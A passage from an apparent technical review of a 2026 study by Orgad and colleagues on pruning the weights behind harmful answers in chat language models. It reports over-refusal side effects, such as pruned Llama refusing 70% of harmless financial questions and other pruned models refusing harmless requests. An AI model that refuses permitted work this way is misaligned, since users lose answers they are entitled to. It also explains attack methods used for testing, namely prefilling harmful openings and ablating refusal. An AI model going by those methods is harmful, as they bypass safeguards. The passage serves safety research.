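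In the combined test, with refusal ablated and the opening supplied, Orgad and colleagues found that pruned models often gave repetitive or empty text. Some answers repeated one sentence, and others repeated a single letter. These answers were not refusals, nor were they the fluent but useless text one might expect from a model that had lost only its harmful knowledge.

Part of the loss of coherence probably comes from the test rather than the pruning. Command A rated the coherence of the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1. The unpruned 14-billion-weight Qwen scored 0.96 under prefilling but only 0.72 after refusal ablation. The ablated model still had a harmfulness score of 0.64, so a model with this much damage can still be quite harmful.

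Pruning harmful-generation weights also made answers less coherent when refusal was left in place. Under prefilling, coherence on harmful requests fell from 0.96 to 0.75 in the same Qwen model and from 0.72 to 0.69 in Llama. On TriviaQA, coherence stayed at 0.94 in Llama and fell from 0.94 to 0.93 in Qwen. Qwen therefore lost coherence mainly on harmful requests, although trivia answers are usually short and give a model less chance to start repeating itself.

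Another experiment makes general damage a less likely explanation. Orgad and colleagues split the Qwen model's layers into two halves and pruned the chosen weights in one half at a time. In the combined test, the model scored 0.70 with the first half pruned, 0.63 with the second half pruned, and 0.13 with both pruned. So a second round of pruning does not by itself break a model whose refusal has already been ablated. The result also suggests that the two halves can compensate for each other, a possibility that B-TAP's one-at-a-time scores ignore.

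### How much harmful ability remains

On the combined HEx-PHI test, the hardest that Orgad and colleagues report for pruned models without further fine-tuning, all three models kept some harmful ability. Llama scored 0.35, the smaller Qwen model 0.13 and the larger one 0.46.

Unpruned Llama scored 0.67 in this test, so pruning removed about half of its score. The unpruned Qwen scores appear only as bars in a chart, but they are probably close to two thirds. With refusal ablated and no prefilling, the two Qwen models scored 0.67 and 0.66 on HEx-PHI, and adding prefilling to refusal ablation only changed Llama's score from 0.69 to 0.67. Pruning one half of the layers in the Qwen models, which seems to have had little effect, left scores between 0.62 and 0.73 in the combined test.

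The table compares these results with those on the AdvBench validation prompts, which Orgad and colleagues set aside for choosing settings. Both sets of scores come from the combined test. The AdvBench scores are for the best setting among those that lowered TriviaQA accuracy by at most five points.

| Model | HEx-PHI, unpruned | HEx-PHI, pruned | Reduction | AdvBench, unpruned | AdvBench, best pruned | Reduction |
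|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.67 | 0.35 | 48% | 0.79 | 0.14 | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | about 0.67 | 0.13 | about 80% | 0.64 | 0.03 | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | about 0.66 | 0.46 | about 30% | 0.66 | 0.06 | 91% |

On AdvBench, pruning appears to remove nearly all of the models' ability to produce harmful answers. On HEx-PHI, the effect is large for one model, moderate for another and fairly small for the third. The larger Qwen model averaged 0.46, so more than a quarter of its answers must have scored above 0.25. StrongREJECT may have scored some of them too high. Orgad and colleagues used their usefulness judge only on fine-tuned models, so there are no usefulness ratings to correct these scores.

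The difference between the two Qwen models doesn't show that harmful ability is harder to prune from larger models. Orgad and colleagues warn against comparing models this way because they did not look for the setting that reduced harmfulness most in each one.

### Why the validation results look better

HEx-PHI prompts do not seem to draw more harmful answers from models in general, since the higher scores on HEx-PHI appear only after pruning. Before pruning, the Qwen models score about the same on both sets of prompts, and Llama scores lower on HEx-PHI.

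The most obvious explanation is that the validation prompts resemble the ones B-TAP used to select weights, since both sets come from AdvBench. If two prompts ask for nearly the same thing, pruning the weights behind one answer will probably spoil the other. HEx-PHI has different requests, and some of them may depend on weights that B-TAP did not select using the AdvBench prompts.

The supplied openings also came from different sources. In validation, a copy of the model with refusal ablated wrote them, along with the answers used to score weights. In the held-out tests, Orgad and colleagues used openings from earlier work by Qi and colleagues. A pruned model may cope better with a harmful opening in an unfamiliar style, because B-TAP selected the weights using answers in the model's own style.

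The choice of settings is a third likely cause. The AdvBench figures in the table show the largest reduction that any setting achieved within the limit on lost accuracy. For the main experiments, Orgad and colleagues instead chose the setting with the highest TriviaQA accuracy among those with a StrongREJECT score below 0.1 on the validation data. If none scored below 0.1, they chose the least harmful setting that kept at least 95% of the original accuracy.

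Under the main selection rule, lowering the harmfulness score further makes no difference once it is below 0.1, so the rule tends to favour gentler pruning. Harsher settings might have reduced harmfulness more on HEx-PHI, while also lowering accuracy more. In Llama, for instance, allowing accuracy to fall by ten points instead of five raised the best reduction in harmfulness on AdvBench from 82% to 97%.

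Choosing the best of many noisy results also makes that result look better than it is. With 100 validation prompts, the exaggeration is unlikely to exceed a few hundredths of a point. It might account for part of the smaller Qwen model's gap of 0.10, but not for Llama's gap of 0.21 or the larger Qwen model's gap of 0.40.

It is hard to say how much each cause contributes. Llama's chosen setting lowered its TriviaQA accuracy from 68% to 64%, which is within the five-point limit. The best setting within that limit scored 0.14 on the validation prompts, so the chosen setting probably scored at least that, and may have scored considerably higher. Running the chosen settings on the validation prompts with refusal ablated would separate the effect of the settings from that of the prompts and openings. If Llama scored about 0.35 there too, the choice of setting would explain the gap. A score near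 0.14 would mean that the effect of pruning carries over only partly to requests and openings unlike those used to select the weights.

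## What pruning costs on benign tasks

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested the pruned models on 17 benchmarks of trivia, reasoning, mathematics, coding and instruction following in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, the revised version of their study. They also used one of these benchmarks, TriviaQA, to help choose which weights to prune, so its results need more careful reading than the rest.

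### How TriviaQA works

Orgad and colleagues asked the model 1,000 randomly chosen TriviaQA questions closed-book, meaning that it had no documents to consult. The model wrote free-form responses, and a response counted as correct if it contained any accepted name for the right answer. For example, either "Mark Twain" or "Samuel Clemens" would be correct for a question about who wrote *Huckleberry Finn*.

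Closed-book question answering is a sensible first test for pruning. The model has to retrieve each fact from its weights, and guessing almost never works, so widespread damage should lower the score. But the scoring is lenient, and a response that apologises and rambles still gets full marks if it eventually mentions the correct answer, such as "Mark Twain".

### Choosing the settings by trivia score

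The main selection rule picks the combination of p and q with the highest TriviaQA accuracy among those that bring the StrongREJECT score below 0.1 on validation data. If no combination does so for a model, the revised study limits the loss in TriviaQA accuracy to 10% of the original value, so a model that started at 50% could not fall below 45%. The first version set this limit at 5%.

The limit applies only when no combination gets below 0.1. Otherwise the rule accepts the best trivia score available, however low it is.

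Using TriviaQA both to choose the settings and to report the drop in accuracy makes the drop look smaller than it is. This is partly because the best score tends to benefit from luck, as with the best validation scores for harmfulness. If ten settings were equally good and each score had an independent error with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, the best score would be about 2.3 points too high on average. The actual bias is probably smaller, because models pruned with similar settings tend to get the same questions right. Testing the chosen setting on new questions would remove this bias.

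The rule also ignores damage to anything except trivia, a more serious problem that new questions would not fix. Suppose two settings reduce harmfulness equally, but one lowers only the trivia score, by three points, while the other lowers trivia by one point and instruction following by ten. The rule picks the second. Trivia is therefore likely to be among the best-preserved abilities of a model pruned this way, and benchmarks that weren't used to choose the setting give a fairer estimate of the damage.

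### Losses on standard benchmarks

Orgad and colleagues give exact figures for two models on TriviaQA, six multiple-choice tasks and WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The multiple-choice tasks cover reading comprehension, common sense and school science, and the reported figure is average accuracy across all six. These tasks are zero-shot, meaning the prompt contains no worked examples. The WikiText measure is perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. Lower is better, and a model that predicted every token with certainty would score 1.

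For comparison, the table also includes the two kinds of pruning that weaken refusal. One prunes from the opposite end of B-TAP's harmful ranking, and the other is the 2024 method of Wei and colleagues.

| Model | Weights pruned | TriviaQA | Six-task average | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | none | 68% | 63% | 6.8 |
| | harmful-generation | 64% | 58% | 7.1 |
| | opposite end of ranking | 67% | 62% | 7.0 |
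| | refusal, 2024 method | 63% | 61% | 8.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | none | 69% | 66% | 5.2 |
| | harmful-generation | 65% | 62% | 5.6 |
| | opposite end of ranking | 69% | 67% | 5.3 |
| | refusal, 2024 method | 64% | 64% | 6.7 |

Pruning the harmful-generation weights lowered both models' TriviaQA scores by four points. A score of 68% on 1,000 questions has a standard error of √(0.68 × 0.32 / 1,000), or about 1.5 points. If the pruned and unpruned models answered separate sets of questions, the difference between their scores would have a standard error of about 2.1 points, and a four-point drop in one model would be borderline. The same drop in two models is less likely to be due to chance.

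If both versions answered the same questions, the comparison is more precise. Suppose pruning turned 70 right answers into wrong ones and 30 wrong answers into right ones. The net loss is still 40 questions, or four points, but the standard error falls to about one point. Either way, a one-point difference on TriviaQA means little. The unpruned models' scores differ by that much between two of the study's tables (68% and 69% for Llama, 69% and 68% for Qwen).

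The six-task average fell by five points in Llama and four in Qwen, and these losses are much less likely to be noise. The standard evaluation sets for these tasks contain about 16,500 questions, so the standard error of the average would be roughly 0.7 points.

These losses are also larger when measured against random guessing. Three of the tasks have two options per question and the other three usually have four, so guessing would score about 37.5% on average. Llama scored 25.5 points above that level before pruning and 20.5 points above it afterwards, so it lost about a fifth of its advantage over guessing. Qwen lost about a seventh. On TriviaQA, where guessing scores close to zero, each model lost about 6% of its score. Choosing settings by TriviaQA may have protected trivia at the expense of other abilities, or the six tasks may simply be more sensitive to damage.

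Pruning raises perplexity modestly. Pruned Llama typically gives each token of a Wikipedia article about 4% less probability than the original model does, and pruned Qwen about 7% less.

The damage depends on which weights B-TAP removes, not just how many. Pruning random weights of similar size left the benign scores unchanged. Pruning from the opposite end of the ranking, with the same p and q, lowered Llama's TriviaQA score and six-task average by one point each and left Qwen's unchanged. The harmful-generation weights must therefore contribute to benign tasks too, even though B-TAP had already kept the weights that mattered most for benign answers.

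Pruning the next-ranked weights instead does not reliably avoid this damage. In Llama, it hurt instruction following more than normal pruning did. In the Qwen models, it did less damage on benign tasks but also reduced harmfulness much less.

### Instruction following

Orgad and colleagues show their results for the rest of the suite in a bar chart without exact figures. The chart covers mathematics (GSM8K and MATH), code (HumanEval and MBPP), instruction following, and knowledge tests such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. They describe utility as largely intact, with the largest drop on instruction following.

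Orgad and colleagues measured instruction following with two tests. IFEval contains instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. In the other test, the models answered prompts from Alpaca, and Command A rated the answers from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, relevance and coherence. A model can do badly on either test because it follows instructions poorly or because it refuses. From the answers, Orgad and colleagues found that the pruned models had become more cautious and tended to refuse too often. They concluded that some of the pruned weights normally suppress refusal.

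Instruction following suffered most, even though B-TAP uses Alpaca examples to decide which weights to protect, probably because those examples barely involve refusal. When someone asks for a bread recipe, the model assigns almost no probability to an apology, so a weight that suppresses refusal has almost no effect on the loss. That weight gets a low benign score, and B-TAP may prune it. The pruned model may still answer the bread question, but it is more likely to refuse harmless questions closer to a forbidden subject.

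If so, adding harmless questions on sensitive subjects to the benign examples might protect some of these weights. But it might also make pruning less effective, because some of the same weights may help the model comply with harmful requests.

### Refusing harmless financial questions

Orgad and colleagues tested this side effect with a set of harmless financial questions, generated from examples they had picked by hand from the financial section of HEx-PHI. They chose finance because models learn to refuse many financial requests, such as those for insider trading strategies, so the weights behind harmful answers might also support legitimate ones.

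| Model | Version | Long answers | Apologies | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | unpruned | 86.4% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| | pruned | 12.1% | 0.0% | 70.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | unpruned | 98.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| | pruned | 93.3% | 73.0% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | unpruned | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| | pruned | 89.7% | 45.9% | 0.5% |

Pruned Llama refused 70% of these harmless questions, and only about one answer in eight was long. The pruned Qwen models nearly always answered, but the smaller one apologised first 73% of the time and the larger one 46%. Orgad and colleagues also noticed a mild loss of coherence.

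For anyone who wants to ask Llama about savings or pensions, this is a much greater loss than four points on a trivia test. TriviaQA could hardly have detected it, because trivia questions are rarely close to anything a model has learned to refuse. The scoring also only checks whether the right name appears, so the smaller Qwen model would have scored the same even if it had apologised before every answer.

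The six-task average is even less sensitive to refusals. Evaluators usually score such tasks by comparing the probabilities that the model gives to the listed options, so the model doesn't write an answer and can't refuse. If Orgad and colleagues scored the tasks this way, over-refusal can't explain the losses of four and five points either, and pruning must have damaged something else as well.

Orgad and colleagues think the financial result follows from their account, because if the pruned weights are closely tied to subjects that the model has learned to refuse, disturbing them should also affect harmless questions on those subjects. That seems plausible, but the user still loses the answer, whether or not the explanation is right. The researchers also chose finance because they expected it to be sensitive, so the effect is probably smaller in most other subjects.

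In another experiment, they found a similar change when they asked each model whether requests were harmful, using prefilling to get past any refusal. Llama labeled 2% of the harmless requests harmful before pruning and 32% after. In the 14-billion-weight Qwen model, the rate rose from zero to 8%. A company that used pruned Llama to screen messages would therefore block many harmless ones.

### Tests for over-refusal

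Some benchmarks test for this problem. XSTest has 250 safe prompts that superficially resemble unsafe ones, such as questions about how to kill a computer process. It also has 200 unsafe prompts, so a model can't do well by answering everything. JailbreakBench includes 100 harmless requests on the same subjects as its harmful ones, and these harmless requests are closer to the situation in the financial experiment.

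In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, Si, Li and colleagues (2026) used these harmless requests to test a different pruning method. They used a version of Wanda to score each weight on unsafe and safe answers, then divided the unsafe score by the safe one. They pruned the model in several rounds until they had removed at least 3% of its weights, thousands of times the share that B-TAP removes. They chose the final model using one set of conversations and reported its utility on another, MT-Bench, in which a language model rates answers to open-ended questions from 1 to 10. Using separate sets avoids the double use of TriviaQA described above.

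The table gives results before and after pruning, with the best of their search strategies.

| Model | Unsafe answers | Harmless requests refused | Utility rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 22.8% → 1.2% | 22.7% → 46.0% | 8.07 → 7.13 |
| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 24.2% → 4.3% | 17.7% → 25.3% | 8.78 → 7.67 |
| Mistral-Small (23B) | 15.8% → 3.8% | 16.3% → 24.3% | 8.90 → 8.06 |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 8.0% → 0.7% | 40.2% → 43.0% | 7.40 → 6.97 |
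| Gemma-7B | 5.7% → 1.0% | 42.5% → 65.0% | 7.35 → 6.48 |
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | 20.2% → 3.7% | 43.0% → 24.3% | 8.61 → 7.13 |

Refusals of harmless requests rose in five of the six models. They doubled in Mistral-7B, while the increase in Qwen1.5 was small enough to be noise. Refusals fell by almost half in the fine-tuned Llama model, but its utility rating dropped by 1.48, the largest loss of the six. A model can therefore become less useful without refusing more, so a study needs to measure both refusals and utility.

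Many of the additional refusals counted after pruning may have been useful answers with a warning attached, much like the apologies from the pruned Qwen models. Si and colleagues also had a language model rate the answers to the harmless requests, and Mistral-7B's average was 7.71 before pruning and 7.73 afterwards. The average should have fallen if the model had flatly refused those requests, unless the judge rated refusals highly.

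The same study shows that a general utility test can fail to detect severe over-refusal. Si and colleagues compared pruning with circuit breaking, a fine-tuning method that makes a model produce random text in place of harmful answers. The circuit-broken Mistral-7B refused all the harmless JailbreakBench requests, yet it scored 8.16 on MT-Bench, slightly higher than the original model's 8.07.

Neither XSTest nor JailbreakBench shows how well a model would serve people whose work involves dangerous subjects. A nurse may need to know the toxic dose of a painkiller, a network administrator how an attack works, and a chemistry teacher which substances are unsafe to store together. These dual-use questions are probably the hardest test for harm pruning, because a good answer contains some of the same facts as a harmful one. Pruning could make a model refuse such questions or, perhaps worse, answer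 them incorrectly. A suitable test would therefore record refusals and factual errors separately.

MMLU could provide part of this evidence, since its subjects include medicine, chemistry and computer security. Comparing losses in those subjects with losses in a subject like history would show whether pruning harms knowledge near dangerous topics more than knowledge in general. MMLU would not detect refusals if the model only had to choose among listed options.

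### Comparing costs between studies

Researchers measure utility in several ways. Wei and colleagues used average accuracy on the same six zero-shot tasks, following earlier work on compression. Si and colleagues used ratings of open-ended answers, which are closer to what a chat user would notice. Papers on defences against harmful fine-tuning often report accuracy on the task the user is training the model to do, such as classifying film reviews. This shows whether the defended model can still learn a new task, but a model that has forgotten much of what it knew could still score well.

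These measures can't be converted into one another. In the study by Si and colleagues, Mistral-7B's rating fell 12%, from 8.07 to 7.13. Under B-TAP, Llama's accuracy fell from 63% to 58%, which is a loss of 8% of its accuracy, or about 20% of its advantage over guessing. The B-TAP loss looks smaller than Mistral-7B's by the accuracy calculation but larger by the advantage over guessing. The two studies also used different models.

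Even on the same model, which pruning method does more damage can depend on the test. Orgad and colleagues ran both B-TAP and the 2024 refusal-pruning method on Llama and the smaller Qwen model. Pruning harmful-generation weights with B-TAP lowered the six-task average more than refusal pruning did, by three points in Llama and two in Qwen. But refusal pruning raised perplexity much more in both models. On TriviaQA, the two methods were within a point of each other.

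A fair comparison of two harm-pruning methods would use the same models and tests, with settings that leave the models equally harmful. It would also have to include questions that a cautious model might wrongly refuse, because B-TAP's largest known loss in benign performance was on such questions.

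## Whether harmful generation is separable from other abilities

Pruning lowers a model's harmfulness score, but it also lowers performance on benign tasks. Harmful generation is separable from other abilities to the extent that pruning can reduce harmfulness without a matching loss on benign tasks. Orgad and colleagues tested this by pruning each model at many settings and plotting its harmfulness against its TriviaQA accuracy. They concluded that models produce harmful answers through a distinct mechanism. The evidence for separability is fairly strong in models with full safety training, but abilities can be separable without each having a distinct mechanism.

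### Reading the trade-off curve

Each point on the plot is one combination of the settings p and q, with harmfulness on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. The unpruned model is at the upper right, and heavier pruning moves it left and down. If harmful generation is separable from other abilities, accuracy drops only near the left end of the curve, which therefore has a sharp bend. If they are entangled, harmfulness and accuracy fall together, and the points lie close to a straight line.

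If harmfulness and accuracy fell in proportion, a model that lost 7% of its accuracy would also lose 7% of its harmfulness. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct starts with an accuracy of 69% and a harmfulness score of 0.58 under prefilling. The study reports the largest reduction in harmfulness that any setting achieved within each limit on accuracy loss, or utility budget. Within a budget of five percentage points, or about 7% of the model's original accuracy, the best setting cut harmfulness by 92.2%, to about 0.05.

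The plot makes pruning look better than it is. It measures harmfulness on AdvBench prompts, but harmfulness fell less on held-out requests. Its vertical axis measures only performance on trivia, so it leaves out side effects such as the refusal of harmless financial questions.

A model's StrongREJECT score can also fall faster than its TriviaQA accuracy for reasons unrelated to harm. StrongREJECT scores are higher for long, specific and coherent answers, whereas a TriviaQA answer need only be a name. Almost any damage to the model might degrade long answers before short ones, and a convincing case for separability has to rule out this explanation.

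### Pruning other weights instead

As the simplest control, Orgad and colleagues pruned weights at random, ignoring the importance scores. In each matrix, they pruned as many weights as B-TAP had, with a similar distribution of magnitudes. They repeated this three times. Harmfulness under all four attack conditions and scores on benign tasks stayed at their original levels.

Pruning random weights shows that the number and size of the pruned weights can't explain the effect. But this test is easy to pass, because almost any 40,000 weights in a model of eight billion can be removed without consequence. Since random pruning did no damage, it can't show whether damage of comparable severity would spoil harmful answers first.

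In the second, harder control, the experimenters exempted the top-ranked fraction q of weights from pruning and pruned the next q instead. They called this "freezing" the top weights, although no training took place. Pruning the next-ranked weights also lowered harmfulness, but by less. Under prefilling alone, pruning either set had similar effects. When refusal was also ablated, the model that had lost the next-ranked weights kept more harmful ability, modestly more in Llama and much more in both Qwen models.

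One explanation for this pattern is that pruning either set strengthens refusal enough to defeat prefilling, but only pruning the top set does much damage to the ability to generate harmful answers. The ranking therefore helps identify the weights that matter most to that ability. But the weights just below the cutoff matter too, which suggests that contributions to harmful answers decline gradually, with no natural point at which to stop pruning.

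### Factual recall as a comparison

If B-TAP could remove any ability this cleanly, the bend would be evidence about the method more than about harmfulness. Orgad and colleagues therefore tried to remove factual recall. They had each model answer 1,000 TriviaQA questions, scored the weights on those answers, protected the weights that Alpaca answers need, and tried a range of settings as before. In all three main models, trivia accuracy and harmfulness under prefilling fell together in a roughly straight line.

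They take this to mean that harmful generation is itself separable, and that the method doesn't make every ability separable. They add that other abilities may be separable too. Orgad likewise said in a February 2026 talk that the effect need not be specific to harm, but that it doesn't hold for every concept. The method also failed to separate Llama's ability to detect harmful requests, since heavier pruning lowered detection, trivia accuracy and coherence together.

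The comparison doesn't settle whether harmful generation is separable, because harmful answers need facts. A model needs knowledge of software to write a malware guide, but it doesn't need the ability to help with malware to answer a question about Mark Twain. Pruning factual recall should therefore lower both trivia and harmful-generation scores, even if part of the model is specialised for harmful generation. The same result would appear if harmful answers were easily disrupted, since any pruning that lowered trivia scores would lower harmful-generation scores too.

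Orgad and colleagues compare pruning to lesion studies in neuroscience, in which researchers infer how the brain is organised from the effects of injuries. The strongest evidence in such studies that two abilities are separate is a double dissociation, where one injury impairs the first ability but not the second, and another injury does the reverse. Harmful generation and refusal show a double dissociation, because pruning either one left the other working. Harmful generation and factual recall show only half of this pattern, so the evidence that they are distinct is weaker.

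A more informative control would target a narrow, harmless behaviour that calls for long answers, such as giving recipes or travel advice. If B-TAP removed that as selectively, separability would be common among narrow behaviours. In the closest existing result, Pochinkov and Schoots tried to remove coding ability. Their method was much less selective, but they pruned whole neurons in older models.

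### From one type of harm to another

Orgad and colleagues also claim that different kinds of harm share weights. To test this, they scored weights using prompts from one category of harm and measured harmfulness on another. They excluded prompts that belonged to both, such as a request for malware that steals personal data, and checked the test prompts by hand. Some category pairs are missing because too few prompts were left.

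For every pair of categories tested, pruning on one substantially reduced harmfulness in the other. In Llama, pruning weights chosen using malware prompts also reduced adult content, hate speech and instructions for physical harm. The effect was strongest in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Orgad explained that after pruning, this model answered harmful requests only with gibberish, while the 32-billion-weight model stayed more coherent and so received slightly higher harmfulness scores.

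The weights themselves also overlap. The measure is the Jaccard index, the number of weights that two sets share divided by the number that appear in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If two sets of 40,000 weights have 10,000 in common, their index is 10,000 / 70,000, or 0.14. Two sets of that size drawn at random from eight billion weights would share about 0.2 weights on average, so even a low index can reflect a real connection. The sets for different harm categories consistently overlapped more with each other than with the set for TriviaQA, where the overlap was close to zero.

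The transfer and overlaps across harm categories are good evidence that the categories share something, but not that they share a concept of harm. Harmful answers in all categories are fairly long and comply with requests that the model would normally refuse. Trivia answers are short, and the model wasn't trained to refuse trivia questions. Weights that help a model keep complying once it has started would produce the same transfer and overlaps.

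An audience member at the talk asked whether the model uses the pruned weights to answer the user at all, or to finish an answer it has already begun. Orgad replied that they seem to be a bottleneck through which information flows during generation. That describes how the weights might work but does not establish their purpose. The study's original title called the mechanism "unified", but the revised title omits the word.

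### How training changes the curve

If safety training creates the separation, base models should have straighter curves than the chat models made from them. The table compares the two under prefilling, allowing a loss of up to five points of TriviaQA accuracy. The third column gives the reduction in harmfulness expected if the curve were straight.

| Model | Accuracy before pruning | Straight-line prediction | Actual reduction |
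|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 62% | 8% | 47.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 69% | 7% | 92.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, base | 50% | 10% | 93.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 68% | 7% | 96.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, base | 54% | 9% | 93.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 68% | 7% | 94.0% |
| Mistral-7B, base | 50% | 10% | 18.3% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 67% | 7% | 65.5% |
| Olmo 3 7B, pretraining | 38% | 13% | 37.1% |
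| Olmo 3 7B, second stage | 33% | 15% | 46.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B, long documents | 39% | 13% | 70.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B, supervised fine-tuning | 43% | 12% | 82.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B, preference optimization | 44% | 11% | 98.0% |
| Olmo 3 7B, reinforcement learning | 45% | 11% | 99.1% |

In Llama, Mistral and Olmo 3, the trained versions do much better than the base models on the same two tests. This is the best evidence that harmful answers are not merely fragile. If general damage always spoiled long harmful answers first, the base models' curves should have bent just as sharply.

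Even so, harmful generation seems partly separable from other abilities in base models before any chat training, and later training increases the separation. Base Llama lost almost half of its harmfulness while losing 8% of its accuracy, a reduction about six times what the straight line predicts. The reduction reached 57.2% when accuracy was allowed to fall by ten points, and went no further when the limit was raised to twenty. Picking the best of many noisy settings inflates all these figures somewhat, but is unlikely to account for a sixfold difference.

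The Qwen base models are an exception, since they were about as separable as the chat models. Orgad and colleagues noticed that these base models already refuse. Under prefilling, 48% of the smaller one's answers and 40% of the larger one's contained a refusal or a warning before any pruning. They suspect that Alibaba included safety examples in pretraining. This is plausible and would make the apparent counterexample support the hypothesis, but it depends on data that Alibaba has not published.

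Refusal and separability tend to go together. Across models and budgets, the reduction in harmfulness under prefilling correlates with the increase in refusals after pruning (reported r = 0.656). This figure seems to come from the first version's budgets, because the revised tables give about 0.62. The correlation is partly built into the scoring, since a model that returns to refusing after a harmful opening gets a low harmfulness score. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct is an exception because its refusals barely rose, although its refusal rate was already 87%, which left little room for an increase.

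### Separability with refusal ablated

The more important comparison also disables refusal. Accuracy in the next table is for the pruned model before refusal ablation, so the budget excludes any damage from the ablation.

| Model | 5-point budget | 10-point budget | 20-point budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 82.3% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 95.2% | 96.6% | 97.3% |
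| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 90.8% | 91.8% | 91.8% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 12.2% | 39.7% | 52.8% |
| Olmo 3, supervised fine-tuning | 38.5% | 38.5% | 55.1% |
| Olmo 3, preference optimization | 83.1% | 94.1% | 97.9% |
| Olmo 3, reinforcement learning | 72.8% | 95.6% | 97.8% |

With a budget of ten points, pruning lowered Olmo 3's harmfulness score from 0.60 to 0.37 after supervised fine-tuning, but from 0.64 to 0.04 after preference optimization. It lowered the score of Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had instruction tuning but no explicit safety training, from 0.66 to 0.40. Most of the separability that the two cases with smaller reductions showed under prefilling must therefore have come from refusal.

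Orgad and colleagues infer that separation develops in two stages. Training first teaches the model to refuse, and further training then concentrates harmful generation in weights that pruning can remove. The second stage coincides with the model refusing more often when its answer is prefilled with a harmful opening. Before any pruning, 46% of these prefilled answers contained a refusal or a warning after supervised fine-tuning, compared with 79% after preference optimization. The second stage doesn't correspond to how often the model refuses ordinary harmful requests, since Latif and colleagues found that nearly all of Olmo 3's gain in safety came during supervised fine-tuning.

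The harmfulness score might instead fall because a model with more persistent refusal recovers more of it after ablation. Orgad said that refusal can't be pruned completely without ruining the model, and that pruned models sometimes fell back into refusing even in the combined test. Some of Llama's answers in that test read like broken, looping refusals. But before the harmful-generation weights were pruned, the ablated models scored between 0.60 and 0.64 at all three stages of Olmo 3's chat training, so ablation worked about equally well at each stage, which is evidence against this explanation. Counting full and partial refusals in the combined test would show how much of the effect remains after accounting for them.

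The comparison also can't separate the effect of safety training from that of training in general. Olmo 3's stages come one after another, so each later model has seen more data of every kind. The second stage of its pretraining already included some safety examples, yet the curve changed much more after the long-document stage, which reused a subset of them. In the talk, Orgad called this the shakiest part of the work and said it was very hard to tell whether the cause was alignment or "just further training". According to the revised study, settling the question needs a more controlled setting. One such experiment would start from the supervised checkpoint and run preference optimization with and without the safety pairs.

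Orgad also said that the number of pruned weights probably differed between these checkpoints and that nobody had compared the numbers. The first version described the effect of training as "compression" into a compact set of weights. The curves show how much accuracy is lost for a given reduction in harmfulness, not how many weights must be pruned to achieve it.

### How much the budget matters

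The first version of the study reported a much smaller reduction for Olmo 3 after preference optimization, 36.6% instead of 83.1%. The figures differ because the two versions defined their budgets for lost accuracy differently. The first allowed a model to lose 10%, 20% or 50% of its starting accuracy, while the revision allows a loss of 5, 10 or 20 percentage points. For a model that starts at 44%, a 10% loss is 4.4 points, slightly stricter than the revision's 5-point limit.

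Converting every budget to points puts the two versions on one scale. All the figures are for refusal ablation combined with prefilling.

| Version | Budget in points | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimization | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (10%) | 4.3–4.5 | 29.2% | 36.6% | 29.3% |
| Revised | 5 | 38.5% | 83.1% | 72.8% |
| First (20%) | 8.6–9.0 | 40.2% | 94.0% | 95.6% |
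| Revised | 10 | 38.5% | 94.1% | 95.6% |
| Revised | 20 | 55.1% | 97.9% | 97.8% |
| First (50%) | 21.5–22.5 | 52.4% | 97.9% | 97.8% |

If both versions used the same runs, the best reduction could not fall as the budget grew. It never falls in the last two columns, so those figures are consistent with one set of runs. In the supervised fine-tuning column, however, it falls from 40.2% to 38.5% as the budget rises from 8.6 to 10 points, and it falls again at the bottom of the column. The revision must have changed some of the results for that checkpoint, though only by a few points.

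The jump from 36.6% to 83.1% therefore depends on a setting that lowered accuracy by between 4.4 and 5 points, a range of about six answers on 1,000 questions. The standard error of a 44% accuracy on that many questions is 1.6 points, so chance could easily have put the setting on either side of the cutoff, and neither figure deserves much weight alone.

The contrast between the training stages is more robust than either number, but it depends on the allowed accuracy loss. At the strictest limit, supervised fine-tuning, preference optimization and reinforcement learning give similar results. Once the limit reaches about nine points, the gap is more than 50 percentage points, and it stays above 40 at higher limits. However, nine points is a fifth of Olmo 3's accuracy, a considerable loss for a model that answers fewer than half of the questions correctly to begin with.

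A budget set in points also allows weaker models to lose a larger share of their accuracy. Ten points is 23% of Olmo 3's accuracy but only 15% of Mistral's. With the budget set at 20% of each model's own accuracy, the results are still 94.0% for Olmo 3 after preference optimization and 39.8% for Mistral.

### Larger models

Separability also seems to depend on model size. Under prefilling, the smallest Qwen2.5 chat model, with 1.5 billion weights, showed no separation. In the seven-billion-weight model, pruning reduced harmfulness but also significantly reduced accuracy, and the 14- and 32-billion-weight models had the best trade-offs between the two. Orgad and colleagues point out that larger models may be easier to prune, but that if their harmful abilities share more weights, a change aimed at one of them is more likely to affect the rest.

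The trend with size is based on only four models from one family, and it may not continue. With refusal ablated, the 32-billion-weight model did slightly worse than the 14-billion-weight one at every budget. Size also isn't the only factor, since the 8-billion-weight Llama and the later versions of the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 are highly separable. Larger models may also just have more spare capacity, so losing a few weights does less damage to their other abilities.

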